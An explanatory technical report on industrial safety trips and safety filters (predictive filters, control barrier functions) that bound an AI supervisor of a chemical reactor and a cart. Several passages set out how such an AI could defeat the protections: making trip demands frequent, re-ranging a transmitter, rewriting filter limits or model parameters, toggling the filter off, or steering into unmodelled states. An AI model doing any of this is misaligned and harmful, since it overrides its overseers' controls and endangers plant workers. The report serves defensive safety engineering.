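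Engineers can misjudge the demand mode even without an AI. King describes a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. The project team expected demands on the drum's high-pressure trip to be rare, until operators of similar plants estimated about 22 a year. Multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg would have led to a SIL 2 requirement, but SIL 1 was enough under the high-demand calculation. King also collected figures on 273 safety functions from five sets of projects and plants, and eight of the functions were in high-demand mode.

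King is concerned that companies pay for more reliability than they need. The reactor has too little reliability, because its designers chose a SIL for rare demands and the AI then made demands frequent.

### A ceiling far above the design

The ceiling at $\lambda$ is reassuring only if the plant can tolerate an accident rate that high. If the plant was designed for a low demand rate $D_0$, the AI can multiply the accident rate by up to about $2/(D_0\tau)$, which is larger the fewer demands the designers assumed. With yearly tests, this factor is 20 for an assumed one demand in 10 years and 20,000 for one in 10,000 years.

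The reactor's LOPA assumed one demand in a hundred years, so the factor is 200. Its target, after counting the relief valve, is that the trip misses at most one demand in 20,000 years. If an AI can make demands arbitrarily frequent, testing no longer helps and $\lambda$ itself must meet that target, which is at most $5.7\times10^{-9}$ failures per hour. That rate requires SIL 4, while the LOPA specified SIL 2.

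More frequent testing is a poor remedy once demands are common. At 95 bar, testing every six months instead of every year cuts accidents from one in 390 years to one in 740. At 96 bar, the same change cuts them only from one in 59 years to one in 61, because a demand usually occurs before a test reveals the failure. To bring the reactor at 96 bar back to one accident in 390 years, technicians would have to test the trip about every four days.

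Lundteigen and colleagues find the same problem in a flare system. To keep its accident rate within the target, the system needs about 4 tests a year if there are 2 demands a year, and 36 tests if there are 20 demands. They consider testing many times a year impractical, partly because the tests wear out the equipment.

If fixed bounds on the AI's settings do not keep $D$ low, the plant has to reconsider the trip. According to the application guidance reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, a demand rate higher than assumed may require adjusting the SIL.

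### Fluctuations that are not Gaussian

The demand rates in the reactor example depend heavily on rare fluctuations, four or five standard deviations from the mean. Process data from normal operation contain few of these, so a Gaussian curve can fit them well and still be wrong near the trip point.

Theodorsen and Garcia (2016), in *Level crossings, excess times and transient plasma–wall interactions in fusion plasmas*, derive a version of Rice's formula for signals made of random bursts. They developed it for plasma at the edge of fusion devices, but the model suits many intermittent signals. The signal has a gamma distribution, which has a longer tail towards high values. Suppose the reactor's pressure has the same mean and standard deviation as before but a slight skewness of 0.2. Demands rise from 0.33 to 6.9 a year at 95 bar, and from 29 to about 150 a year at 96 bar. The accident rate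 at 95 bar is then one in 67 years instead of one in 390, so the reactor would have been near its ceiling before the AI changed anything.

The ceiling does not depend on the shape of the fluctuation, so it is a sounder basis for a safety case than the demand rate, provided the ceiling is acceptable for the plant.

Counting every missed demand as an accident overstates the risk from fluctuations like these. In the Gaussian model, the pressure stays above 100 bar for about half a minute on average before falling back by itself. A missed demand is dangerous if the reaction speeds up above 100 bar, or if the cause is a control failure that keeps pushing the pressure higher.

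The formula also treats demands as independent, but bad settings are more likely to cause several trips in one week and then none for months. For a given yearly total, this clustering lowers the accident rate because only the first demand after a failure can cause an accident. Demands that coincide with a failure of the trip are much more dangerous.

### Wear, repairs and restarts

A constant $\lambda$ leaves out wear from the trips themselves, which is usually reasonable for electronic parts. For moving parts, engineers often start from the number of operations a part survives, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) does for the contactors that cut a robot's power. The machinery standard ISO 13849 uses $\text{B10}_D$, the number of operations by which 10% of parts have failed dangerously. The dangerous failure rate is roughly $0.1\,n/\text{B10}_D$,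 where $n$ is the number of operations a year.

At 29 trips a year, wear would double the reactor's $\lambda$ only if a tenth of its shutoff valves failed within about 170 operations (their B10D). If the AI's settings tripped the plant after every daily restart, a B10D of about 2,100 would be enough to double $\lambda$. Wear therefore matters more for a plant that trips repeatedly than for the reactor at 96 bar. It also raises the ceiling, which a higher demand rate alone does not do.

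Successful trips also give some information about the equipment. Jin and colleagues examine whether a plant can count them as tests. Under their conditions, someone must inspect the equipment after each demand, and the demand counts as a test only for the kinds of failure it could have revealed. For example, the pressure may fall when the reactor's shutoff valve closes even if the valve leaks slightly, so a successful trip doesn't rule out a small leak. Jin and colleagues consider only demands that pose no danger, which excludes crossings of 100 bar.

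The ceiling at $\lambda$ also requires the plant to stay shut down while its trip is out of service. Tveit simulated what happens if the plant keeps running during repairs. At 1,000 demands a year, accidents rose from about one a year to six, and they kept growing with the demand rate. Bypasses have the same effect. If technicians bypass the reactor's trip for eight hours a year while the plant runs at 96 bar, those hours add 0.027 accidents a year, more than the 0.017 from all the trip's failures. At 95 bar, the same bypass would add only 0.0003.

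Shutting down and restarting carry their own risks, which $H$ does not include. Suppose each shutdown and restart has a one in 1,700 chance of causing a serious accident. At 29 trips a year, these accidents would be as frequent as those from missed demands. Their frequency grows in proportion to the number of trips, with no ceiling. If a process is dangerous to restart, there is reason to limit how often the AI can cause a trip, even if the trip works every time.

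### Failures that channels and layers share

A second complete trip, with its own transmitter, logic unit and shutoff valve, seems to solve much of the problem, because if either chain can stop the feed, an accident requires both to have failed. Assuming negligible repair time, Tveit gives the accident rate of such a pair as $D(\lambda\tau)^2/3$ when demands are rare and $2\lambda^2/D$ when they are frequent. For the reactor, this is about one accident in 30,000 years at 95 bar and one in 48,000 years at 96 bar. If somebody checks both chains after each trip, more demands would make accidents slightly rarer, because a demand can reveal that one chain has failed while the other still works.

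These figures assume that the chains fail independently. The beta-factor model is the usual way to correct them, and according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. It splits each chain's failure rate into two parts:

$$\lambda=(1-\beta)\lambda+\beta\lambda.$$

The first part covers independent failures. The second covers common causes that disable both chains at once, so the pair behaves like a single trip with failure rate $\beta\lambda$.

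*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated $\beta$ from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. The estimates range from 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the handbook being updated. With the report's 12% for shutdown valves, the reactor with both trips would have an accident about once in 3,000 years at 95 bar and once in 490 years at 96 bar. Most of these accidents would come from shared failures, which bring back the sixfold increase that the second chain seemed to remove.

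The same dependence can exist between the control system and the trip. Treating such layers as independent can make a LOPA too optimistic, according to *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis*.

Creef, in *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems*, suggests treating the control system and the safety system as two channels with one common purpose, and looking for whatever couples them, such as a shared configuration tool, network or design team. Creef works for HIMA, which sells safety systems, so his preference for separate products is unsurprising, but the list is useful for reviewing an AI's access rights. He also notes that Hauge and colleagues studied sensors and actuators, not control systems. Their values of $\beta$ therefore cannot be assumed to apply to coupling between control and safety systems.

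Suppose that a tenth of the trip's failures also cause a demand, as when a shared transmitter sticks at a low reading. Each of these failures leads straight to an accident. At 95 bar, the accident rate rises from one in 390 years to about one in 250 years. At 96 bar, it stays at one in 59 years, because a demand follows almost every failure at that pressure anyway.

The higher setpoint also triggers the alarm more often. With the mean at 96 bar, the pressure rises through the 97 bar alarm limit about six times an hour, compared with 1.4 times at 95 bar, so operators will find it harder to pick out an alarm that needs action.

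All these calculations assume that the AI can change $D$ but not $\lambda$. Suppose it can also re-range the trip's transmitter, and once every ten years it does so in a way that disables the trip. The rate of dangerous failures would then rise almost sevenfold, and at 96 bar the reactor would have an accident about every nine years instead of every 59.

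## Proofs for predictive safety filters and control barrier functions

The case for a safety filter rests on a proof that the plant stays within its limits for any sequence of proposed commands. If the proof's assumptions hold, additional bad commands do not increase the danger, whereas more frequent demands at the reactor make an accident more likely.

### States from which the plant can stay safe

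A plant can be within all its limits now and still be certain to break one later. Consider a cart rolling towards a wall at 10 m. Once a second, a controller sets its acceleration $u$ to a value between −1 and 1 m/s². The position $p$ in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second then follow

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+v_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+u_k.$$

At 9 m and 2 m/s, the cart has not hit anything, but a second later it will be at 11 m whatever the controller does.

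Filters therefore have to protect a smaller set of states than the limits describe. A set is invariant under a given controller if a plant that starts in the set never leaves it. It is control invariant if every state in it has some permitted input that keeps the plant inside. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, call the largest such set within the limits the maximal control invariant set. It contains every state from which the plant can respect its limits forever. A cart that brakes fully for $n$ seconds travels $nv-n(n-1)/2$ metres, so its maximal set consists of the states with

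$$p+nv-\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\le 10\qquad\text{for every } n\ge 0.$$

At 5 m and 2 m/s, the cart is in this set because full braking would stop it at 8 m. *Safety, Stability and Performance in Learning-Based Control Using Predictive Control Methods* (Didier, 2025) describes filtering as a projection, in which the filter replaces the proposed input with the nearest one that lets the plant satisfy its constraints at all later times.

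### The predictive safety filter

For a large plant, engineers may be unable to compute the maximal set. A predictive safety filter avoids this computation by searching for a single safe plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger developed the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) so that a reinforcement learning algorithm could experiment on a machine without exceeding the machine's limits.

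Let $x(k)$ be the state at step $k$ and $u_{\text{prop}}(k)$ the command that the optimizer proposes. In the basic form given by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_{\text{prop}}(k)\rVert$$

subject to

$$x_0=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in\mathbb{X},\qquad u_i\in\mathbb{U}\qquad(i=0,\dots,N-1),\qquad x_N\in\mathcal{S}_f.$$

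The set $\mathbb{X}$ contains the states within the plant's limits, and $\mathbb{U}$ contains the inputs that the actuators can deliver. The terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}_f$ is a control invariant set within $\mathbb{X}$ that engineers work out beforehand. It can be small and simple. For the cart, it consists of the states in which the cart is at rest at any position up to the wall.

The filter sends the first input $u_0$ to the plant and solves the problem again one step later. If some safe plan begins with the proposed command, the smallest possible change is zero and the filter passes the command unchanged. The plant need not follow the rest of the plan, which is only a fallback. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues point out that the plan does not have to serve the task. For example, a plan that stops the cart is good enough for a filter, but useless to an optimizer whose task is to move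 the cart somewhere.

### Why a safe plan always remains

Suppose the filter finds a plan at step $k$, with inputs $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ and predicted states $x_1^*,\dots,x_N^*$. The proof uses this plan to construct one for step $k+1$.

1. The filter applies $u_0^*$. If the model is exact, the plant arrives at $x_1^*$, which is within the limits.
2. The remaining inputs $u_1^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ are still available. From $x_1^*$, they take the plant through the same states as before and end at $x_N^*$, inside $\mathcal{S}_f$.
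3. This plan is one input short. Because $\mathcal{S}_f$ is control invariant, some permitted input $\bar u$ keeps the plant in $\mathcal{S}_f$ for one more step. Add it to the end.
4. The new plan has $N$ permitted inputs. Its states are within the limits, and its last state is in $\mathcal{S}_f$, so it meets every constraint of the problem at step $k+1$.

A plan at one step therefore guarantees a plan at the next. By induction, if a plan exists when the filter starts, one exists at every later step, and the plant never leaves $\mathbb{X}$.

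The plan constructed in this proof shows that the filter has at least one safe plan to choose from. The filter may choose a different one, since it picks the safe plan whose first input is closest to the new proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$. The proposal appears in the filter's objective but in none of its constraints, so no proposal can rule out a safe plan.

The original 2018 filter has a weaker requirement for the terminal set. A known controller must keep the plant within its limits after it has entered $\mathcal{S}_f$, but the plant may leave $\mathcal{S}_f$ itself, so step 3 can fail. The filter then searches for a plan of $N-1$ steps, then $N-2$, and so on, and the tail of the last full plan always provides one. If it finds no full plan before the plant reaches $\mathcal{S}_f$, the known controller takes over. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*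 (2026) contains a similar result for stored plans, whose unused inputs can serve as a backup for up to $N$ steps. Such a backup would also cover a step at which the solver fails to finish in time.

### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose the cart is at 5 m and moving at 2 m/s when the optimizer proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s². The table gives the cart's position and speed in three cases. In the first, the cart accelerates as proposed and then brakes fully. In the second, the filter replaces the proposal. The third has the same filter, but the brakes deliver at most 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

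| Time (s) | Proposal passed | Proposal filtered | Filtered, weak brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m, 2 m/s | 5 m, 2 m/s | 5 m, 2 m/s |
| 1 | 7 m, 3 m/s | 7 m, 2 m/s | 7 m, 2 m/s |
| 2 | 10 m, 2 m/s | 9 m, 1 m/s | 9 m, 1.2 m/s |
| 3 | 12 m, 1 m/s | 10 m, 0 m/s | 10.2 m, 0.4 m/s |
| 4 | 13 m, 0 m/s | 10 m, 0 m/s | 10.6 m, 0 m/s |

The filter changes +1 to 0, because even +0.1 would put the cart 0.3 m past the wall. If the optimizer keeps proposing +1 every second, the filter sends −1, −1 and then 0 each time after that, and the cart stands at the wall.

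This filter needs to plan at least three steps ahead. With a two-step horizon, it would accept only plans that stop the cart within two seconds, so it would immediately brake fully. With a one-step horizon, it would find no plan. A longer horizon lets more proposals through but takes more computation.

With weak brakes, the cart passes the wall by 0.6 m. The proof fails at its first step because, after one second of braking, the cart is moving at 1.2 m/s instead of the predicted 1 m/s. Its next position is then 10.2 m whatever the control input, so the filter's problem has no solution.

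### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the plan with a limit on how fast the plant may approach the boundary. The idea extends a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942. The safe set is defined as the states where some smooth function $h(x)$ is at least zero. If the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point of the boundary. A filter that enforces only this condition has to change the command abruptly at the boundary, whereas a CBF starts to act further inside the set.

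Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider plants of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$. The function $h$ is a CBF if, at every state, some permitted input satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate of change of $h$. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, and a common choice is $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ with a constant decay rate $\gamma$. The filter then solves

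$$\min_{u\in\mathbb{U}}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to the same inequality.}$$

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and a constraint that is linear in $u$. Solving it takes far less computation than searching for a plan.

The proof is short when $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$. The condition gives $\dot h+\gamma h\ge 0$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(e^{\gamma t}h\Big)=e^{\gamma t}\big(\dot h+\gamma h\big)\ge 0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

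If $h$ starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. This holds even if new cost weights make the proposal jump, because $h$ itself does not jump. If a disturbance pushes the plant out of the safe set, the same inequality brings it back towards the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues consider this useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push the plant out.

For the reactor, put the filter's boundary at 98 bar this time, so that $h=98-p$. Let the command $u$ be the rate at which the pressure rises, in bar per minute, and let the decay rate be 0.5 per minute. Then $\dot h=-u$, and the condition becomes

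$$u\le 0.5\,(98-p).$$

At 96 bar, the filter cuts a proposed rise of 3 bar per minute to 1. It would pass the same proposal unchanged at 92 bar or below, and it allows no rise at the 98 bar boundary. If the optimizer keeps proposing 3, the gap to the boundary shrinks from 2 bar to 0.74 after two minutes and never reaches zero. However, the pressure passes the 97 bar alarm after 1.4 minutes and stays above it. For the alarm to remain a useful warning, the filter's boundary has to be below 97 bar.

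Ames, Coogan and colleagues also give a converse. If some controller can keep the plant in a bounded, closed set with a regular boundary, then the function describing that set satisfies the CBF condition. So in principle the method works for any such set, but finding one and its function is hard.

### Input limits, delays, sampling and deadlock

The reactor example is easy because the command acts directly on the rate of pressure rise. For the cart, the obvious choice $h=10-p$ gives $\dot h=-v$, which does not contain the acceleration at all. The input affects the distance to the wall only through the speed, one derivative later. Ames, Coogan and colleagues handle such delayed effects by placing a condition on higher derivatives of $h$. For a cart that moves in continuous time, one version is $\ddot h+2\dot h+h\ge 0$, or

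$$u\le (10-p)-2v.$$

This works if the brakes are unlimited. Suppose they deliver at most 1 m/s² and the cart is at 0 m, moving at 4.4 m/s. It can still stop in time, since full braking takes $v^2/2=9.7$ m. The condition allows any acceleration up to 1.2 m/s², so the filter passes a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the cart needs 10.1 m to stop and has less than 9.6 m left. The condition eventually requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, and the filter's quadratic program then has no solution.

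A better function takes the brakes into account. Ames, Coogan and colleagues start from a known backup manoeuvre and define $h$ as the smallest margin the plant would reach while carrying it out. For full braking, this gives $h=10-p-v^2/2$ while the cart moves towards the wall. At the boundary, full braking keeps $h$ at zero, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. With several constraints, there may be no input that satisfies all of them, even if each can be satisfied alone. For linear plants, engineers can test for this. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) reduces the test at a given state to a finite set of linear inequalities. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a solution exists at all later times. For complex nonlinear plants with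 limited inputs, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues still consider how to find CBFs systematically an open problem.

Computers add another difficulty, because they update commands at intervals while the proof assumes continuous correction. If the reactor's filter ran only every five minutes, the 1 bar per minute it allows at 96 bar would take the pressure to the trip in four. As *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) explains, meeting the condition only at the sampling times is not enough for safety, and the filter needs a margin for what happens in between. A discrete-time version of the condition, described by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, limits the change in $h$ from one sample to the next:

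$$h(x_{k+1})-h(x_k)\ge-\alpha(h(x_k)),\qquad \alpha(r)\le r.$$

With five-minute steps, the fastest rise it could allow at 96 bar is 0.4 bar per minute. This guarantees protection only at the sampling times. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) extends the guarantee to all times by adding a margin proportional to the sampling interval. Its method needs no separate treatment of delayed effects. Delays between computing a command and applying it require a further correction. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) bases this correction on a backup controller that holds its command between updates.

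A filter can also leave the plant stuck. Suppose a mobile robot heads for a goal on the far side of a long wall. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall and keeps the part along it, so the robot slides to the point nearest its goal and stays there. If somebody nudges it sideways, it returns. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes such resting points, which the filter creates and the original controller did not have. The reactor held at 98 bar is similarly stuck. If a supervisor raises the reward for throughput again, the proposals grow but the pressure does not change.

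### Shields, Simplex and reachability

Other methods find the same protected set in different ways. For a system with finitely many states and actions, a program called a shield can find the safe states by deleting the unsafe ones. If the cart's position, speed and acceleration take only whole-number values, the program first deletes every state beyond the wall. It then deletes any state from which all three accelerations lead to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. It first deletes the state at 10 m and 2 m/s, because the next position is 12 m. It then deletes the state at 7 m and 3 m/s, because every acceleration leads from it to 10 m at 2 m/s or more. At 5 m and 2 m/s, the shield blocks +1, which would lead to 7 m and 3 m/s, and allows 0 and −1. Model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as a simulation-based relative of the predictive filter,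 simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for the best plan.

In the Simplex architecture, an experimental controller runs the plant until the plant reaches the edge of a set that a trusted safety controller can keep invariant, and then the safety controller takes over. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace the idea of a separate safety mechanism to Seto and colleagues, who proposed such switching in 1998. The switch is simple, but near the edge it can flip back and forth rapidly unless the safety controller keeps control for a minimum time. The reactor's trip resembles a Simplex switch whose safety controller only closes a valve and does not hand control back. Its designers relied on an estimate of how far the pressure can rise before the valve has closed, rather than on a computed invariant set.

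Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the maximal set itself. For each state, it finds the input sequence that maximizes the smallest future margin to the limits. The states where that margin is zero or more form the maximal set. The usual methods evaluate this margin on a grid. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues computed it for a pendulum with two state variables on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 drone model has 12 state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{24}$ points. The predictive filter avoids the grid by planning only from the current state, but it must solve an optimization problem at every step.

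### When the model is wrong

A robust filter replaces the exact model with a bound on its error. Suppose the cart's engineers assume its brakes can deliver only 0.8. With a horizon of at least four steps, the filter now changes the proposal of +1 to −0.2, and the cart stops at the wall even if the brakes are that weak. If the brakes deliver 1, the only loss is that the cart slowed down earlier than necessary.

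For general plants, Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter tightens the limits along the plan. At step $i$ of the plan, each limit shrinks by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the allowance at the first step, and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation from the plan. Values near 1 mean slow removal. The reserved room lets the next plan absorb any error that has occurred in the meantime, but it can use up most of the allowance. A simulated pendulum example uses $\rho=0.999$, $\epsilon=0.02$ and a horizon of 50 steps. By this formula, the terminal constraint keeps only about 1% of its original allowance.

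The same remedy works for CBFs. Suppose the reactor's pressure rises 0.4 bar per minute faster than the command intends. The filter from the earlier example would let the pressure settle at 98.8 bar, where it commands a fall of 0.4 bar per minute and so cancels the error. An error of 1 bar per minute would raise the pressure to 100 bar and activate the trip. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how CBFs behave under such perturbations of the model. If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.4 bar per minute, they can subtract 0.4 from the permitted rise. At 96 bar, the filter then allows 0.6 bar per minute instead of 1, and the pressure stays below 98 bar.

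A robust filter's guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bound, and some disturbances have no bound. The Gaussian fluctuations in the reliability calculations, for example, can be arbitrarily large, though large ones are rare. If the filter holds the mean pressure at 98 bar and cannot correct these fluctuations, the pressure reaches the trip about 1.4 times an hour, compared with once in three years at a mean of 95 bar. So the choice of boundary largely determines how often the trip has to act.

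A proof still needs a bound on uncertainty when the model is learned from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves that a plan always remains available, assuming that predictive uncertainty has a maximum and that the terminal set stays invariant despite the uncertainty.

Soft constraints are for cases where no safe plan exists. Hard constraints often have no solution in practice because of sensor noise and unmodelled dynamics (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024, *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*). A soft-constrained filter lets the plan exceed the limits by a slack and penalizes the slack, much as the reactor's MPC does. It always returns a command, but the guarantee usually ends once the plant has broken a limit, and the plant may never get back within its limits.

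Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 filter restores part of the guarantee. It first computes the smallest slack the current state requires, then looks for the command closest to the proposal that needs no more slack than that. Limits that tighten along the plan, together with a CBF for the last predicted state, make the total slack fall at every step, so the plant returns to the states where the hard-constrained filter works. Recovery helps only if there is a margin between the limit and damage, as there is for a reactor that drifts from 98 to 98.6 bar. It doesn't help a cart that is 0.6 m past the wall, because the cart has already crashed.

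A penalty can also make the filter depend on the proposal again. Suppose the reactor is at 96 bar and a soft filter with one-minute steps minimizes the squared change to the proposal plus 10 for each bar above 98. For a proposed rise of 7 bar per minute, it allows 2, and the pressure stops at 98. For a proposed rise of 10, it allows 5, and the pressure reaches 101. Because the change is squared, a sufficiently extreme proposal outweighs any fixed penalty per bar. The supervisor that keeps raising the reward for throughput would produce such proposals. Minimizing the unsquared distance, as Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues do, avoids this if the penalty is large enough. The two-stage filter also avoids it, because its slack depends only on the current state. Clipping each proposal to what the actuators can deliver limits the problem.

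### Every proposed input

For a hard-constrained filter, the result holds for every sequence of proposed commands. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe the plant and filter together as a safe system, to which people can connect any learning algorithm or even a human driver. If an AI cuts the penalty $\rho$ in the reactor's MPC from 50 to 2, triples the reward for throughput or deletes the limit $p_{\max}$, the MPC will propose different commands, but the proof already covers them. It also covers the worst sequence an AI could find by studying the filter's code.

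A proof holds whatever the optimizer does, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. Tests cannot give this assurance, because a hundred trials with one set of cost weights are evidence about those weights and become less relevant when an AI writes new ones. The proof assumes that the model's error and the disturbances stay within their stated bounds, that the state estimate is accurate, and that the actuators do what the filter expects. It also assumes that the plant starts in a state from which a safe plan exists. An AI that can switch the filter off for a while could break this last assumption by switching it back on when no safe plan is left.

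The guarantee no longer holds if the filter reads its limits or model from values that the AI can write. In the reactor, changing the limit from 98 to 103 makes the filter pass the proposed 3 bar per minute at 96 bar, and the pressure reaches the trip in about 1.7 minutes. Raising the decay rate from 0.5 to 5 per minute instead leaves the continuous-time proof valid, but a filter that updates once a minute would then pass the same proposal and let the pressure reach 99 bar. For the cart, if the AI changes the braking limit from its true value of 1 to 2, the proof is correct only for a cart with the stronger brakes. The filter then passes an acceleration of +0.5, and the actual cart ends 1.5 m past the wall.

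Some of these numbers look like ordinary tuning parameters. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter, engineers set the required probability of staying safe. Setting it to zero virtually disables the constraint that keeps plans where the model is reliable. The paper suggests that users might lower this probability during an exploration phase and raise it for long-term operation. This is reasonable for a person running an experiment, but an AI supervisor with access to the setting could use it to remove most of the protection.

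An AI can also undermine the assumptions without writing to the filter. "Every proposed input" includes only inputs that pass through the filter. In the earlier hotter-feed example, the AI changed a temperature setpoint, and the pressure rose three times as fast as the designers had assumed. A filter on the feed valve alone would not check that change, which would make its model of the plant wrong. If the temperature command also passes through the filter, engineers can restrict plans to the range of temperatures and pressures where they have checked the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger include a constraint of this kind.

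An optimizer that proposes +1 at every opportunity also makes the filter brake hard every time, which may wear the brakes down until they deliver 0.8. A filter that refits its model from operating data raises a similar concern, since the optimizer influences which states the plant visits and therefore which data the filter learns from.

The 2018 theorem's probabilistic guarantee requires an error bound that holds at all states and inputs at once, with a chosen probability such as 95%. The AI's choice of commands then cannot lower the probability of staying safe. Checking that the bound holds for 95% of the data from normal operation is much weaker, because an optimizer can move the plant into conditions where the bound fails and keep it there.

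### Harm within the limits

The theorem covers only the quantities in the constraint set. A filter that limits the reactor's pressure does nothing about its temperature, the composition of its product or a leak in the pipe outside. Adding constraints helps with hazards that people have identified and can measure, but each added constraint shrinks the safe set and needs its own part of the model.

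The theorem does not cover production either. Ames, Coogan and colleagues use a distinction from computer science, where Lamport introduced the notion of safety in 1977. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A cart that stands at the wall forever is safe in this sense. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) puts both aims into one quadratic program. In the 2019 overview's version, the program can relax the performance condition when it conflicts with the safety condition, which stays hard. An AI can therefore stop production, or spend weeks making a worthless product, without breaking a limit.

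Keeping each intervention small does not guarantee a small total loss either. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to compare practical filters with an idealized one that was given all future proposals. The ideal filter overrode early commands and could then leave the later ones alone, while the practical filters kept correcting commands as they arrived. A real filter cannot plan its interventions this way because the optimizer's later proposals are usually unknown, especially if an AI may rewrite the optimizer's cost function in the meantime.

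Cumulative damage is harder to handle. A reactor whose pressure swings between 90 and 98 bar may never exceed its pressure limit, but every swing adds fatigue to the vessel. Engineers can treat the accumulated damage as another state variable with its own limit. Since damage never decreases, the plant can remain forever only in states that add no more of it, such as a shutdown. The terminal safe set must then consist of shutdown states, and the filter must stop the reactor while the vessel has enough fatigue life left for the shutdown.

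## Tests of safety filters on machines and in simulation

Safety proofs for a filter cover every command that an optimizer could send, provided the machine meets the proofs' assumptions. Tests show how filters perform on machines that may not meet those assumptions, but researchers can try only some controllers, for a limited number of runs.

### A model car and a 23-tonne loader

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) describes an early hardware test with a 1:28 scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 cm wide. A person drove the car with a joystick, normally at first, then deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter, which replanned 80 times a second, changed the steering and throttle and kept the car on the track. In a second test, a neural network learned to imitate a racing controller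 while the filter was on. The filter corrected it repeatedly in the first round of training, but made almost no major corrections by the fifth.

The paper plots these drives but does not report the number of runs or a failure rate, and it includes no laps without the filter. It does show that a predictive filter can keep up with a fast machine. The test did not fully meet the proof's conditions, because the terminal set was invariant only where the track's curvature was constant, and the filter treated the track edges as soft constraints so that it would always find a plan.

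In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) put a predictive filter on a 23-tonne Caterpillar loader. A policy trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty for unsafe driving proposed speed and steering commands about four times a second. The filter corrected these commands, and a lower control level turned the corrected commands into engine, brake and steering inputs.

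For the machine test, the team placed the reference path 0.75 m from the walls of a corridor. The loader is 3 m wide, so following the path exactly would have put its side about 0.75 m past the wall. The filter kept the side about 0.5 m from the wall and then brought the loader back to the path. This resembles a supervisor writing a bad setpoint, because the policy worked as intended and the target was wrong. However, the test was a single run, and the team did not drive the same corridor without the filter.

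The team also compared three filters on one simulated obstacle course. The basic filter, which changes only the next command, and as little as possible, began switching rapidly between commands in front of the first obstacle and never got past it. The team's own filter, which also penalizes departures from the policy's planned trajectory, finished the course in 137 seconds and stayed at least 1.1 m from every obstacle. A third filter, which compares commands over the whole horizon but ignores position, took 177 seconds and was off its target by an average of 3.6 m, versus 1.5 m for the team's filter. There were no collisions with any of the filters, so the choice of filter mattered here for production and transmission wear.

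### Deliberately bad commands

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) sent bad commands to three simulated systems, with 100 runs per setting. In most settings, the commands were the output of a standard linear controller plus noise with a nonzero mean, which pushes the system steadily in one direction. This is a reasonable stand-in for a rewritten cost function, since an optimizer whose cost function favors excessive pressure will keep issuing commands that raise it.

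One study compared a conventional predictive filter with a new filter that solves a small quadratic program, whose parameters are set by reinforcement learning rather than derived from a plant model. The table gives the share of time steps outside the limits for some of the harder settings.

| System and task | Proposed commands | No filter | Predictive filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
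| Four water tanks, steady level | bias of 5 | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Four water tanks | maximum input for 50 steps, then zero | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart with a pole, holding still | bias of 5 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart with a pole, holding still | bias of 8 | 85% | solver failed | 0% |
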